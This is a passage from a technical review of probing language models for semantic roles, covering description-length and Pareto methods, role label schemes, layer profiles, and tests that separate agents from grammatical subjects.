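Here α is a distribution over the weights θ that both sides agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution that training produces. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, which is small if β stays close to α. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels using weights drawn from β. Training with this code removes units that the probe does not need.

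### Random labels and random layers

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using the two-layer network that had shown low selectivity. The table gives online codelengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
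| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take 1.7 times as many bits to encode because the probe for them is larger. After training with the variational code, the probe for random tags kept 214 and 137 units in its two hidden layers, out of 1,000 each, compared with 33 and 49 for real tags.

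Codelength was also less sensitive than accuracy to the set-up. On the embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones at eight of the ten probe sizes, but codelength was shorter for the real tags at all ten. Changing the random seed reversed the ranking of the first and second layers by accuracy but not by codelength.

For semantic roles, Voita and Titov used the edge-probing data with its 66 labels. They compared ELMo with the same kind of random-weight baseline that Tenney and colleagues used. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they include separate figures for roles, which Tenney and colleagues did not report.

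| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Variational code (thousand bits) | Online code (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 81.1 | 411 | 381 |
| First layer, random weights | 84.4 | 306 | 365 |
| First layer, trained | 91.9 | 228 | 212 |
| Second layer, random weights | 84.5 | 306 | 363 |
| Second layer, trained | 90.2 | 272 | 245 |

The online code uses about 0.35 bits per label with the trained first layer, compared with 0.61 with the random one. All three measures rank the inputs in nearly the same order, so for roles, description length mainly confirms the accuracy results.

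The two codes differ greatly on how much random layers help, although Voita and Titov say that the codes agree. Compared with the embeddings, the random first layer achieves 31% of the trained layer's gain in accuracy, 57% of its reduction in variational code length, and only 9% of its reduction in online code length. One possible reason is that random layers hold cues that a fairly small probe can use but needs many examples to find. On another task, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained second layer than for the random one, while the online code was clearly shorter. Researchers who report only one code should therefore be cautious in saying how much training helps.

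Researchers still use description length, mostly to probe for properties other than semantic roles. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies the online code to features of speech sounds, and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it to locate information about gender. Their compression scores are not directly comparable, because the first paper divides the uniform codelength by the online codelength and the second does the reverse. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) use description-length probes in work on explanations of model behaviour.

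### The effect of dataset size

Description length can rank layers differently depending on how many examples a study has. Suppose a third layer in the invented example encodes only word order, and nine clauses in ten are active. A probe on this layer quickly learns that the first noun is the agent and stays at 90% accuracy. Its codelength for the 1,600 labels is 804 bits, shorter than the slow probe's 891 bits, although the slow probe ends up more accurate. The slow probe would have the shorter code only after about 2,080 labels. A short code can therefore be a sign that the probe has found a shortcut.

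Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found such a reversal on real data. They also probed ELMo for parts of speech, and measured codelength in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits):

| Examples | Embeddings | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

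With 461 examples the embeddings look best, and with the full dataset they look worst. Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss ε instead of a dataset size. If L(i) is the expected loss after training on i examples, their two measures are:

surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

With ε set to 0.1 nats, the first layer needed about 238,000 examples and the second about 475,000, while the embeddings never reached the target. With 461 examples, the method shows that no layer has reached the target yet, which is more useful than a premature ranking.

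The researcher still has to choose ε. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) avoids this choice by subtracting the trained predictor's test loss instead. In the invented example, this leaves 90 bits for the fast probe, 433 for the slow one, and only 53 for the word-order probe, which learns a worse rule sooner. The excess is therefore informative only alongside the final accuracy. A fixed target of 0.29 bits per label would have ruled out the word-order probe, because its loss never falls below 0.47.

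### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) keep accuracy and complexity separate. They train many probes on the same activations and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier.

Suppose four role probes have these scores, with complexity on a scale from 0 to 1:

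| Probe | Complexity | Accuracy | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 75% | yes |
| B | 0.3 | 88% | yes |
| C | 0.6 | 87% | no, B is simpler and more accurate |
| D | 0.8 | 90% | yes |

The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes the frontier in one number. Here it is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.77. A layer gets a high value if even simple probes do well on it. Pimentel and colleagues advise publishing the curve too, because the number alone doesn't show the trade-off.

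"Pareto Probing" (Pimentel et al., 2020) measures a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its matrix and by the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values and roughly measures its size. For neural network probes, the paper measures how many shuffled labels the network can memorize. This resembles a control task, except that each occurrence of a word gets its own label and the network is scored on its training set instead of new sentences.

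Rewarding simplicity alone gave absurd results, with the simplest linear probes doing best on one-hot vectors, which encode only the word's identity. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT on part-of-speech tagging at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task, which is so easy that looking up each word's label in the training data is 86% accurate in English.

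They therefore switched to a harder task, in which the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. Marathi was an exception, with BERT scoring lower than fastText (0.25 compared with 0.27), perhaps because there were only about 3,000 words of training data.

Edge probing for roles resembles the easier tasks because the probe only has to label the pairs it is given. The probe by Wu and colleagues also has to find the related words, so it would probably show clearer differences between models on such a plot.

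### Agreement with selectivity

Selectivity, codelength and accuracy-complexity curves all penalize probes that succeed by memorizing, but they can still rank layers differently. In Voita and Titov's part-of-speech results, the second layer has the highest selectivity, at 7.9 points, compared with 5.6 for the first layer and −2.6 for the embeddings. But the first layer has the shortest codelength for real tags. Subtracting that codelength from the codelength for random tags, which are the control task, puts the second layer ahead again, with a difference of 602,000 bits compared with 419,000 for the first. The rankings therefore disagree because only some measures include the control task, not because some use bits instead of accuracy.

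*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomizing the labels and randomizing the representations are equivalent ways to control a probe. Later results from Li and colleagues are hard to reconcile with this, because their prompting probe looked worst under the random-label control and best under the random-weight control. The equivalence may hold for idealized probes but not for trained ones.

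All of these measures still require judgment. Usable information depends on the probe family, the online code on the training method and the number of examples, and the variational code on the distribution α. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues show that a particular choice of α turns the code length of a linear probe into a penalty on its nuclear norm, and they warn that researchers could choose α to favour the probes they like.

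### Simple or powerful probes

Having few parameters does not guarantee that a probe can do little work of its own, which is the usual argument for linear probes. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a nearly linear probe to test whether models encode the answers to reasoning problems. They argue that the probe has too few parameters to solve hard problems alone, and report that on a model with random weights it does no better than always choosing the most common answer. That is roughly true of most of their tasks, but on the easier multiple-choice questions from one set of deduction problems, the probe scored 55 to 57% on the random model, compared with 25% for the most common answer.

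Linear probes can also underestimate a model. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) point out that some representations need a curved boundary between labels. Instead of choosing a probe, they group the training examples into single-label clusters, with no overlap between clusters that have different labels. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate the labels perfectly. For 17 part-of-speech tags, BERT and ELMo needed 17 clusters, while RoBERTa-large needed 1,487. But a linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of RoBERTa-large's training examples, so the cluster count seems to make a very small departure from linearity look large.

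*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) offers a less arbitrary way to choose. It proposes that a probe should have the same form as the part of the model that might read the information. A linear probe with a softmax matches a model's output layer. For roles, an attention head may be a better match, because it can relate a verb to its arguments. Leaving out scaling, a head compares the activations of a predicate and an argument by computing

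(W_Q h_p)·(W_K h_a) = h_pᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) h_a

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce its queries and keys. This is a bilinear score of limited rank, 64 in GPT-2 Small. A bilinear probe of the same rank would therefore measure how much role information one such comparison could use, whereas a large network might find information that no single head could extract.

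## How the label scheme and the layer change the result

Researchers use codelengths and Pareto curves to compare layers on one set of role labels, usually PropBank's. A probe trained on a different role scheme can rely on different layers of the same model.

### Four schemes for one sentence

VerbNet, a dictionary of English verbs, groups verbs that behave alike grammatically, such as "earn", "fetch" and "gain". It uses one list of about 30 general roles for every group, such as Agent, Beneficiary and Instrument, whereas PropBank uses numbers whose meanings are specific to each verb. FrameNet groups verbs and nouns by the kind of situation they describe, called a frame, and each frame has its own roles. Proto-roles replace labels with properties that a participant has to varying degrees.

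The table labels "Mary bought the book from John" in all four schemes, with some typical properties in the last row.

| Scheme | Mary | the book | John |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | ARG0 | ARG1 | ARG2 |
| VerbNet | Agent | Theme | Source |
| FrameNet | Buyer | Goods | Seller |
| Proto-roles | aware, took part by choice | changed possession | aware, took part by choice |

In "John sold the book to Mary", John is ARG0 in PropBank, Agent in VerbNet and Seller in FrameNet, while Mary is ARG2, Recipient and Buyer. A probe can therefore get many PropBank labels right by finding the subject, but for FrameNet it also needs information about the verb.

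The linguist David Dowty proposed proto-roles because some participants fit no single label. In "John ran into the house", John could be an agent, because he starts the movement, or a theme, because he is the one who moves. Dowty listed two sets of properties:

- **Proto-agent:** takes part by choice, is sentient, causes a change in another participant, moves relative to another participant, and exists independently of the event.
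- **Proto-patient:** changes state, changes bit by bit as the event proceeds (like a lawn during mowing), is affected by another participant, stays still relative to another participant, and does not exist independently of the event.

The subject of "build" has all the proto-agent properties, and the object has all the proto-patient ones. The subject of "fear" is less agent-like, since people do not choose to fear something and do not cause an event by fearing it. PropBank labels do not show such differences. In "He loved everything about her", an example from Conia and Navigli, PropBank labels the lover ARG0, the same label it gives someone who throws a punch, while FrameNet labels him Experiencer.

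Annotators rate each property on a five-point scale by answering questions such as how likely it is that a participant was aware of being involved. A probe then predicts a rating for each property instead of choosing a label.

### The same texts under three schemes

Tenney and colleagues found that context helped less with proto-roles than with PropBank roles, but the two sets of labels also came from different amounts of data. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) avoided this problem by using English and German texts that each had PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet labels. The English texts contained 23,900 arguments and the German texts 5,500, all with core roles.

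The linear probes were trained on multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model that covers 104 languages. The accuracies below are the best that each probe reached on the validation set during training, so they are slightly optimistic.

| Scheme | English labels | English accuracy | German labels | German accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 96% | 10 | 71% |
| VerbNet | 23 | 94% | 29 | 73% |
| FrameNet | 189 | 92% | 300 | 59% |

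The English scores are close, considering that FrameNet has almost 40 times as many labels as PropBank. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute the lower German scores to the smaller training set.

Their main interest was in which layers the probe used. As in edge probing, the probe learned a weighted average of all layers, but it learned separate weights for the predicate and the argument. Kuznetsov and Gurevych then compared these weights with those of probes for simpler tasks, which they call anchor tasks. If p and q are the layer weights for a role probe and an anchor task, the difference between them is

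KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_l log(p_l / q_l)

where the sum runs over the layers. A small value means that the two probes draw on similar layers.

The scheme made little difference for the argument: the English PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet probes all relied on roughly the same layers as a probe for grammatical dependencies. For the predicate, the PropBank probe also used those layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on lower layers, similar to those used by probes that identify the word itself. The VerbNet probe used somewhat deeper layers than the FrameNet probe, which fits VerbNet's use of grammar to group verbs.

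The German PropBank probe behaved like the VerbNet and FrameNet probes, even though its labels are numbers like those in English PropBank. Researchers converted the German labels from FrameNet-style annotation and kept the numbers consistent within each frame. Predicting them therefore requires grouping verbs by meaning, which probably explains the similarity. Layer weights can evidently reflect a difference between two datasets that share a name and a label format.

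Kuznetsov and Gurevych infer that the lower layers encode the verb's sense, that is, which of its dictionary meanings applies. A simpler explanation is that the probe mainly needs to identify the verb. If most verbs in the data evoke only one frame, the verb's identity is usually enough to find the frame, and lower layers tend to make words easy to identify. The results of Conia and Navigli, who probed for verb senses directly, fit this explanation better.

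### Roles in the predicate's own activation

Conia and Navigli trained probes on the predicate's activation to predict either its PropBank sense or the set of roles that appear with it. The table gives results for verbs with BERT, using accuracy for senses and micro-averaged F1 for roles.

| Input | Sense, linear probe | Roles, linear probe | Roles, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with random weights | 84.8 | 72.8 | 75.9 |
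| BERT's embedding | 84.7 | 75.1 | 76.3 |
| Weighted average of BERT's layers | 94.4 | 85.7 | 89.4 |

Accuracy on senses is 84.8% even with random weights, because most predicates in PropBank have their first listed sense. Context adds almost ten points, and the probe that uses context weights the layers fairly evenly, with slightly more weight on the top ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models encode sense in their lower layers, though PropBank senses differ from FrameNet frames.

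For roles, the probe draws almost entirely on layers 6 to 10 of 12. In PropBank, a verb's sense determines which roles it can have, but not which of those roles a particular sentence fills. "The boy ate" and "the boy ate the apple" use the same sense of "eat", but only the second has an ARG1. The role probe therefore needs information about the rest of the clause.

The network beats the linear probe by 3.7 points on the trained model and by 3.1 points on the random one, so most of its advantage comes from its greater capacity to learn the task. Its higher role scores therefore do not show that BERT stores roles in a nonlinear form.

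Nouns can be predicates too. "Destruction" has a destroyer and a thing destroyed, and "writer" even names its own agent. Conia and Navigli tested whether a role probe trained on verbs would work on nouns, and the reverse:

| Probe trained on | F1 on verbs | F1 on nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs, BERT | 85.7 | 63.3 |
| Nouns, BERT | 67.5 | 77.5 |
| Verbs, random weights | 72.0 | – |
| Nouns, random weights | – | 68.5 |

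Both transferred probes scored lower than the random-weight probes, and the results for RoBERTa were similar. Conia and Navigli conclude that the model represents the roles of verbs and nouns differently. They also found that the probe weighted the layers in nearly the same pattern for noun senses and noun roles, but not for verb senses and verb roles.

The comparison with random weights overstates the failure to transfer. A random-weight probe trained on nouns has learned how often each role occurs with nouns, unlike the verb-trained BERT probe. If noun predicates more often lack an expressed agent, for example, a probe that predicts an ARG0 for almost every predicate will score lower on nouns even if BERT encodes roles identically for nouns and verbs. A fairer control would be a random-weight probe trained on verbs and tested on nouns.

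Transfer between languages looks more promising. In multilingual BERT, role probes trained separately on English and Chinese verbs both gave little or no weight to about the first five layers and a relatively large weight to layer 8. The useful layers are therefore similar, but a probe trained on English still might not work on Chinese, because the model could encode roles along different directions for each language in the same layer.

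### Predicting proto-role properties

Kuznetsov and Gurevych also trained a linear probe for each of eleven proto-role properties. The mean squared error ranged from 0.47 for whether the participant was sentient to 1.29 for whether it existed as a physical object. They take the lower errors as evidence that proto-roles are decodable, contrary to earlier reports, but these errors are hard to interpret without knowing how much the ratings vary. If the variance of the sentience ratings were 0.5, always guessing the average would do almost as well as the probe. If it were 3, the probe would explain 84% of the variation. The larger variance is more plausible, because people are clearly sentient and objects clearly aren't.

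In the layer weights for the argument, several properties had profiles like that of grammatical dependencies. Most of these were proto-agent properties, which were also the properties that subjects had most often in the annotated data. The probes may therefore have predicted some of them by detecting the subject.

*On the Proto-Role Properties Inferred by Transformer Language Models* (Proietti, Lebani and Lenci, 2024) predicted ratings from the verb's activation instead of the participant's. It used a linear map to predict 14 properties of the subject for 1,954 verb occurrences, and the same properties of the object for 787. It compared the predictions with human ratings using Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and equals 1 when they agree perfectly. The "by verb" correlation uses the 14 ratings for one verb occurrence, and the "by property" correlation uses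 the ratings of one property across verbs.

| Model | Subject, by verb | Object, by verb | Subject, by property | Object, by property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| DistilBERT | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Subjects were easier than objects for every model, as in the same researchers' 2022 study. Model size made little difference. GPT-2 XL has about 21 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M but scored only 0.01 higher on subjects. Proietti and colleagues conclude that BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT encode proto-roles better than the two left-to-right models.

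Much of that difference may come from taking the activations at the verb. On subjects, the four models' by-property scores are within 0.04 of one another. The large gaps are on objects, which GPT-2 XL and Pythia have usually not processed by that point. Taking activations from the end of the sentence would make the comparison fairer.

The study also lacks a strong baseline. Replacing the activations with random numbers gave correlations of about zero, but it also removed all information about which verb was used. Knowing the verb alone should help a great deal, since the subject of "decide" is nearly always aware and the subject of "evaporate" almost never is. The correlations therefore show that verb activations carry proto-role information, but not how much of it depends on the rest of the sentence.

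In a second experiment, Proietti and colleagues held the verb constant by using 50 verbs that work both with and without an object, as in "Jennifer baked the potatoes" and "The potatoes baked". Dowty's theory implies that the subject is more agent-like when the verb has an object. For all four models, probes trained on other transitive sentences predicted higher awareness, volition, sentience and instigation for the subjects of sentences with an object. The reverse pattern for properties such as change of state was weaker.

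In the two left-to-right models, this result cannot come from detecting the object, because at "baked" the model has processed only "Jennifer baked" or "The potatoes baked". Any difference must come from the subject noun, and the probe may have learned only whether that noun refers to something aware. A pair such as "The chef moved the table" and "The chef moved" would test the effect of the construction itself, but only with activations from later in the sentence.

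### Two ways to credit a layer

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, introduced two widely used summaries of where a model encodes a property. One starts from the weights s₀ to s_L that a probe learns when it averages all the layers. The weights sum to one, and their centre of gravity is

E_s = Σ l × s_l

If a probe gave layers 4, 5 and 6 weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the centre of gravity would be 5.

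The other summary measures how much each layer improves the score. Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained a series of probes, giving the first only the embeddings, the next the embeddings and layer 1, and so on. If Score(l) is the score with layers up to l, then

Δ_l = Score(l) − Score(l − 1)

E_Δ = Σ l × Δ_l / Σ Δ_l

where both sums start at layer 1. E_Δ is called the expected layer. Suppose a role probe scores 75 with the embeddings and then 81, 87, 90 and 91 as four layers are added. The gains are 6, 6, 3 and 1, so the expected layer is (6 + 12 + 9 + 4) / 16, or about 1.9. The 75 points from the embeddings have no effect on this figure, which describes only what context adds.

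The summaries measure different things. A layer that repeats information from earlier layers can have a large weight but add no gain. Neighbouring layers of a transformer have similar outputs because each layer only adds to the activation it receives, so weight can often shift between them with little effect on the probe's predictions.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick found that tasks appeared in BERT in the same order as in a traditional language-processing system: parts of speech, grammatical structure, names of people and places, semantic roles, and finally which phrases refer to the same thing.

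Individual sentences do not always follow that order, and the layers at which the role probe finds the right label vary from one sentence to another. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "smoked" means "defeated", the role probe converged on ARG1 for Toronto by layers 2 to 3, while the name probe's prediction changed from a place to an organization only in layers 3 to 7. In a sentence beginning "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the role probe did not predict ARG0 for the subject until layers 6 to 9, after the other probes had identified "china today" as a name.

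An average can also hide such variation within a layer profile. A probe that gave equal weight to layers 2 and 10, and none to the others, would have a centre of gravity of 6, a layer it does not use. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found that the centre often differs from the peak. They probed a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT on four tasks, none of them role labelling. For parts of speech, the probes kept improving on verbs after levelling off on nouns, and became worse at recognizing adjectives and adverbs in later layers. Semantic roles could differ in the same way, so ARG0, ARG1 and time phrases are worth plotting separately.

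### The effect of distance

The order of tasks may depend less on semantics than on how far apart the relevant words are. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) defined an example's context length as the distance from the earliest to the latest word in the spans a probe receives. For semantic roles, those spans are the predicate and the argument. They confirmed the experimental results for BERT, then recalculated the expected layer using examples of different lengths.

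Including longer examples raised the expected layer for roles, as it did for grammatical dependencies and two other tasks. A dataset with many distant arguments will therefore make role labelling appear to happen in later layers than a dataset with short, simple clauses will.

This can reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected layer for identifying phrase types is 3 for short examples and 6 for long ones, and that for roles it is 4 and 7. Roles are one layer deeper at either length. But if all the role examples are short and all the phrases are long, the expected layer is 4 for roles and 6 for phrases. Slobodkin and colleagues found such a reversal for these two tasks, using role pairs with a context length of at most 2 and phrases with a length of at least 9.

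Different mixtures of lengths can put the seven tasks in 196 different orders. Many of these mixtures are unrealistic, so the number overstates the uncertainty about ordinary text. A more realistic test gave both tasks in a pair the length distribution of one of them. This still changed the gap between one pair by 1.24 layers and reversed the order of some pairs.

They recommend plotting the expected layer separately for each range of lengths. The objection does not affect Kuznetsov and Gurevych's comparison of role schemes, because all three schemes label the same pairs of words at the same distances.

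### The best layer in other models

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) notes that researchers have largely abandoned attempts to assign linguistic tasks to layers, partly because earlier methods could not separate the possible explanations, and that few studies went beyond BERT. In one exception, Griffiths and Musolesi trained separate probes on each layer of two GPT-2 models and three models from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI built for studying how models change with size.

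| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for roles | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 17 | 71% |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 10 | 42% |

Griffiths and Musolesi describe a depth gradient in both families, but the best layer is relatively shallower in the larger GPT-2 model and relatively deeper in the larger Pythia models. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have the same number of layers and similar numbers of parameters, yet their best layers are seven apart. In the four small models that Griffiths and Musolesi trained themselves, the best layer was at or next to the top.

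The two families differ in training data and in details of their design, and the comparison cannot show which of these matters. The task may also affect the result, because these probes had to find answers to questions, so the best layer depends partly on where the model connects the question to the sentence. When several layers score almost equally, a small change in the data can also change which one scores best. Even so, a range from 17 to 92% gives little support to a general rule that transformers encode roles in their middle layers.

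### What a layer profile can show

A layer profile can show how early a given probe can read a role. If a linear probe on layer 4 clearly beats its baselines, the role is linearly decodable by that point, though an earlier layer may have computed it and passed it on. If a linear probe on layer 10 scores lower, the model may still encode the role in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read.

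Comparisons of layer profiles are more informative when only one thing changes. The PropBank and FrameNet probes used the same model, sentences and word pairs, so the difference between their profiles is good evidence that the labels affect which layers a probe uses. Comparing roles with coreference in different datasets gives much weaker evidence about the order in which a model processes language.

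Profiles are also useful in practice, even without an explanation for them. Conia and Navigli improved a full role-labelling system by replacing BERT-large's top four layers with two learned averages of all its layers, one for predicate senses and one for arguments. This raised F1 from 91.7 to 92.5. Training the system to predict each verb's set of roles as well raised it to 92.8.

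## Separating agents from subjects

In most English clauses, the agent is the subject, comes before the other participants, and is a person or an animal. A probe trained on such clauses can find agents by detecting any of these properties, whatever the label scheme or layer. To show that the probe detects agency itself, researchers need sentences in which the agent lacks these properties.

### Why ordinary text is not enough

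People can often assign roles from vocabulary alone. Papadimitriou and colleagues cite experiments in which English and Russian speakers successfully guessed which of two nouns was the subject of a simple clause, without seeing the word order or any context.

*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes earlier work in which a Korean version of GPT-2 seemed to classify roles by combining two rules of thumb. One was that the agent is the first noun, and the other was that it is the noun with the nominative ending, which usually marks subjects.

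Collecting more ordinary text doesn't help separate agents from subjects, because the properties stay correlated however large the sample. Random-weight baselines don't help either. Griffiths and Musolesi used one to measure what pretraining contributed to their role scores, but that contribution could be largely better information about subjects. Their questions also give a cue, since "Who took a walk?" implies that the answer is a person or an animal.

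### Order and voice

In a simple clause with two participants, word order and voice together determine which noun is the agent, and each can be written as a number. Let x be +1 for the first noun and −1 for the second, and let v be +1 in an active clause and −1 in a passive one.

| Noun | x | v | x × v | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, active ("**The tiger** punched the panther") | +1 | +1 | +1 | agent |
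| Second, active ("The tiger punched **the panther**") | −1 | +1 | −1 | patient |
| First, passive ("**The panther** was punched by the tiger") | +1 | −1 | −1 | patient |
| Second, passive ("The panther was punched by **the tiger**") | −1 | −1 | +1 | agent |

The role is the product of the two numbers. A linear probe that receives x and v separately can only compute

score = ax + bv + c

and answer "agent" when the score is positive. The scores of the two agents are a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. Those of the two patients are a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c. Labelling all four nouns correctly would require 2c to be both positive and negative, so the probe gets at most three right. With a = b = 1 and c = −1, for example, it calls a noun the agent only if it comes first in an active clause, and its one mistake is the agent of the passive.

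That rule scores 75% when half the clauses are active but 95% when nine in ten are, so unbalanced data can hide the problem almost completely. Accuracy on balanced data falls to 50% if the probe has to pick one agent per clause by comparing the scores of the two nouns. The difference between those scores is always 2a, whatever the voice, so the probe picks the same position every time.

If a linear probe labels clearly more than 75% of nouns correctly on balanced data, that is good evidence that the activations already combine word order and voice. The same score from a probe with a hidden layer would be weaker evidence, because that probe can combine them itself.

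However, a linear probe can succeed even if the activations don't represent agency. Suppose they also contain a number z that is 1 for a noun after "by" and 0 otherwise. The score x + v − 1 + 4z then labels all four nouns correctly. An attention head that attends to the previous word or two could supply z without representing who did what.

### Sentences that separate the cues

Reversible sentences deal with vocabulary, as long as each noun is the agent in half of them. Using equal numbers of active and passive clauses deals with word order. But the first noun is still the subject in every simple clause, and separating those two properties takes other constructions, such as clefts:

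| Sentence | First noun | Subject of the punching clause | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther. | tiger | tiger | tiger |
| The panther was punched by the tiger. | panther | panther | tiger |
| It was the panther that the tiger punched. | panther | tiger | tiger |
| It was the tiger that the panther was punched by. | tiger | panther | tiger |

The agent is the first noun in two of these sentences and the subject in two. The first noun is also the subject in two. If the same sentences are added with the animals swapped, the nouns themselves don't indicate which animal is the agent either.

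A probe could still pass by finding the noun that would be the subject if the clause were active. To distinguish this from finding the agent, a test needs active clauses whose subject is not the agent, such as "the panther received a punch from the tiger" or "the window broke". Most role-probing studies that balance voice do not include such clauses.

Testing a probe on constructions absent from its training data helps detect rules that work for only one construction. For example, a probe that identifies agents in passives by the word "by" can't use that rule in "it was the panther that the tiger punched". If the probe instead uses a representation of agents that the model shares across all constructions, its accuracy should stay about the same.

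Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, built one of the most recent balanced tests. They wrote sentences in groups of four, in which a target noun such as "doctor" is either the agent or the patient and comes either first or second. The 2,400 sentences describe three pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse, and include active and passive clauses, clefts, relative clauses and sentences about giving. They tested Qwen3.6-27B and the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3.

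A linear probe on the last token's activations predicted whether the target was the agent with 97.5 to 98.9% accuracy. That is far above the 75% it could reach if the activations encoded order and construction only separately, so they must combine the two. But the training set included the same pairs of people and the same constructions as the test set, so the probe could have learned a separate pattern for each construction, or for doctors and nurses in particular.

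### Earlier probes of subjects and agents

Before these tests, researchers mostly probed for subjects and objects and then checked what else affected the probes' outputs. *Deep Subjecthood* (Papadimitriou, Chi and colleagues, 2021) trained small networks on activations from multilingual BERT in 24 languages, using 1,012 subjects and 1,012 objects of transitive verbs for each language. It left passives out of the training data to test the probes on them afterwards.

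In "the lawyer was chased by a cat", a probe for grammatical subjects should classify the lawyer with the subjects, and a probe for agency should classify the lawyer with the objects. The predictions were in between, even at layer 10, where the probes separated ordinary subjects and objects well. Among nouns with the same grammatical role, being animate also raised the predicted probability of "subject" by 16 percentage points.

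Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that the model's encoding of subjects depends partly on meaning. The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit a simpler account in which the probe learned several cues that nearly always agree in active clauses. In a passive clause, the noun's position and the verb's form favor different labels, so a probe that uses both cues will give a score near the middle. The probe's hidden layer of 64 units could also have combined the cues in ways that the model does not.

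Papadimitriou and colleagues' 2022 study, which compared nouns in expected and unexpected places, also tested word order directly. They took sentences from annotated text and automatically swapped the subject and object, turning "a girl raises her hand" into "a hand raises her girl". In the higher layers of BERT and GPT-2, the probes classified both versions accurately. Both versions contain the same words, so vocabulary cannot explain the high accuracy.

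To check whether the probes relied only on which noun came earlier, the researchers scrambled the sentences so that no word moved more than two places. Accuracy on nouns in unexpected roles fell close to chance. They infer that rough position is not enough and that the models track finer details of syntax. In short clauses, though, the scrambling can also change rough position. In "the chef chopped the onion", the chef can move from second to fourth place and the onion from fifth to third, reversing their order. The study also did not vary voice, so it shows that the models represent subjects and objects, but not whether they represent agents and patients.

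In *BERT Shows Garden Path Effects*, Irwin, Wilson and Marantz (2023) probed for roles in sentences that readers tend to misread at first. In "the player tossed the ball interfered with the other team", someone tossed the ball to the player, but most readers initially think the player tossed it. The player is the goal (recipient) of "tossed" and the agent of "interfered".

They trained one linear probe for agents and another for goals on PropBank text. On BERT-base, the agent probe was 85% accurate and the goal probe 76%, both well above their accuracy on the control tasks. The researchers then applied the probes to 24 sentences of each type below. The table gives the average probabilities for the noun in the player's position.

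| Sentence type | Agent | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| The player tossed the ball interfered with the other team. | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| The player who was tossed the ball interfered with the other team. | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| The other team interfered with the player tossed the ball. | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| The other team interfered with the player who was tossed the ball. | 0.31 | 0.72 |

The player is the goal of "tossed" in all four rows, but the goal probe detects this only when the player comes after the main verb. Adding "who was" rules out the wrong reading but hardly changes the probabilities, so misreading cannot fully explain the result. Irwin and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes assign roles by rules of thumb, such as word order.

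The probe, rather than BERT, may be using the rule of thumb. In ordinary text, subjects are usually agents and goals usually follow the verb, so a probe can learn these patterns whether or not BERT relies on them. A probe given only the noun also has no input specifying which verb's role to report.

### Comparing whole sentences

Denning and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether language models separate roles from syntax. They first published it in a 2024 conference paper that mainly covered BERT and GPT-2. The 2025 version has more data from people and full results for Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter model Persimmon.

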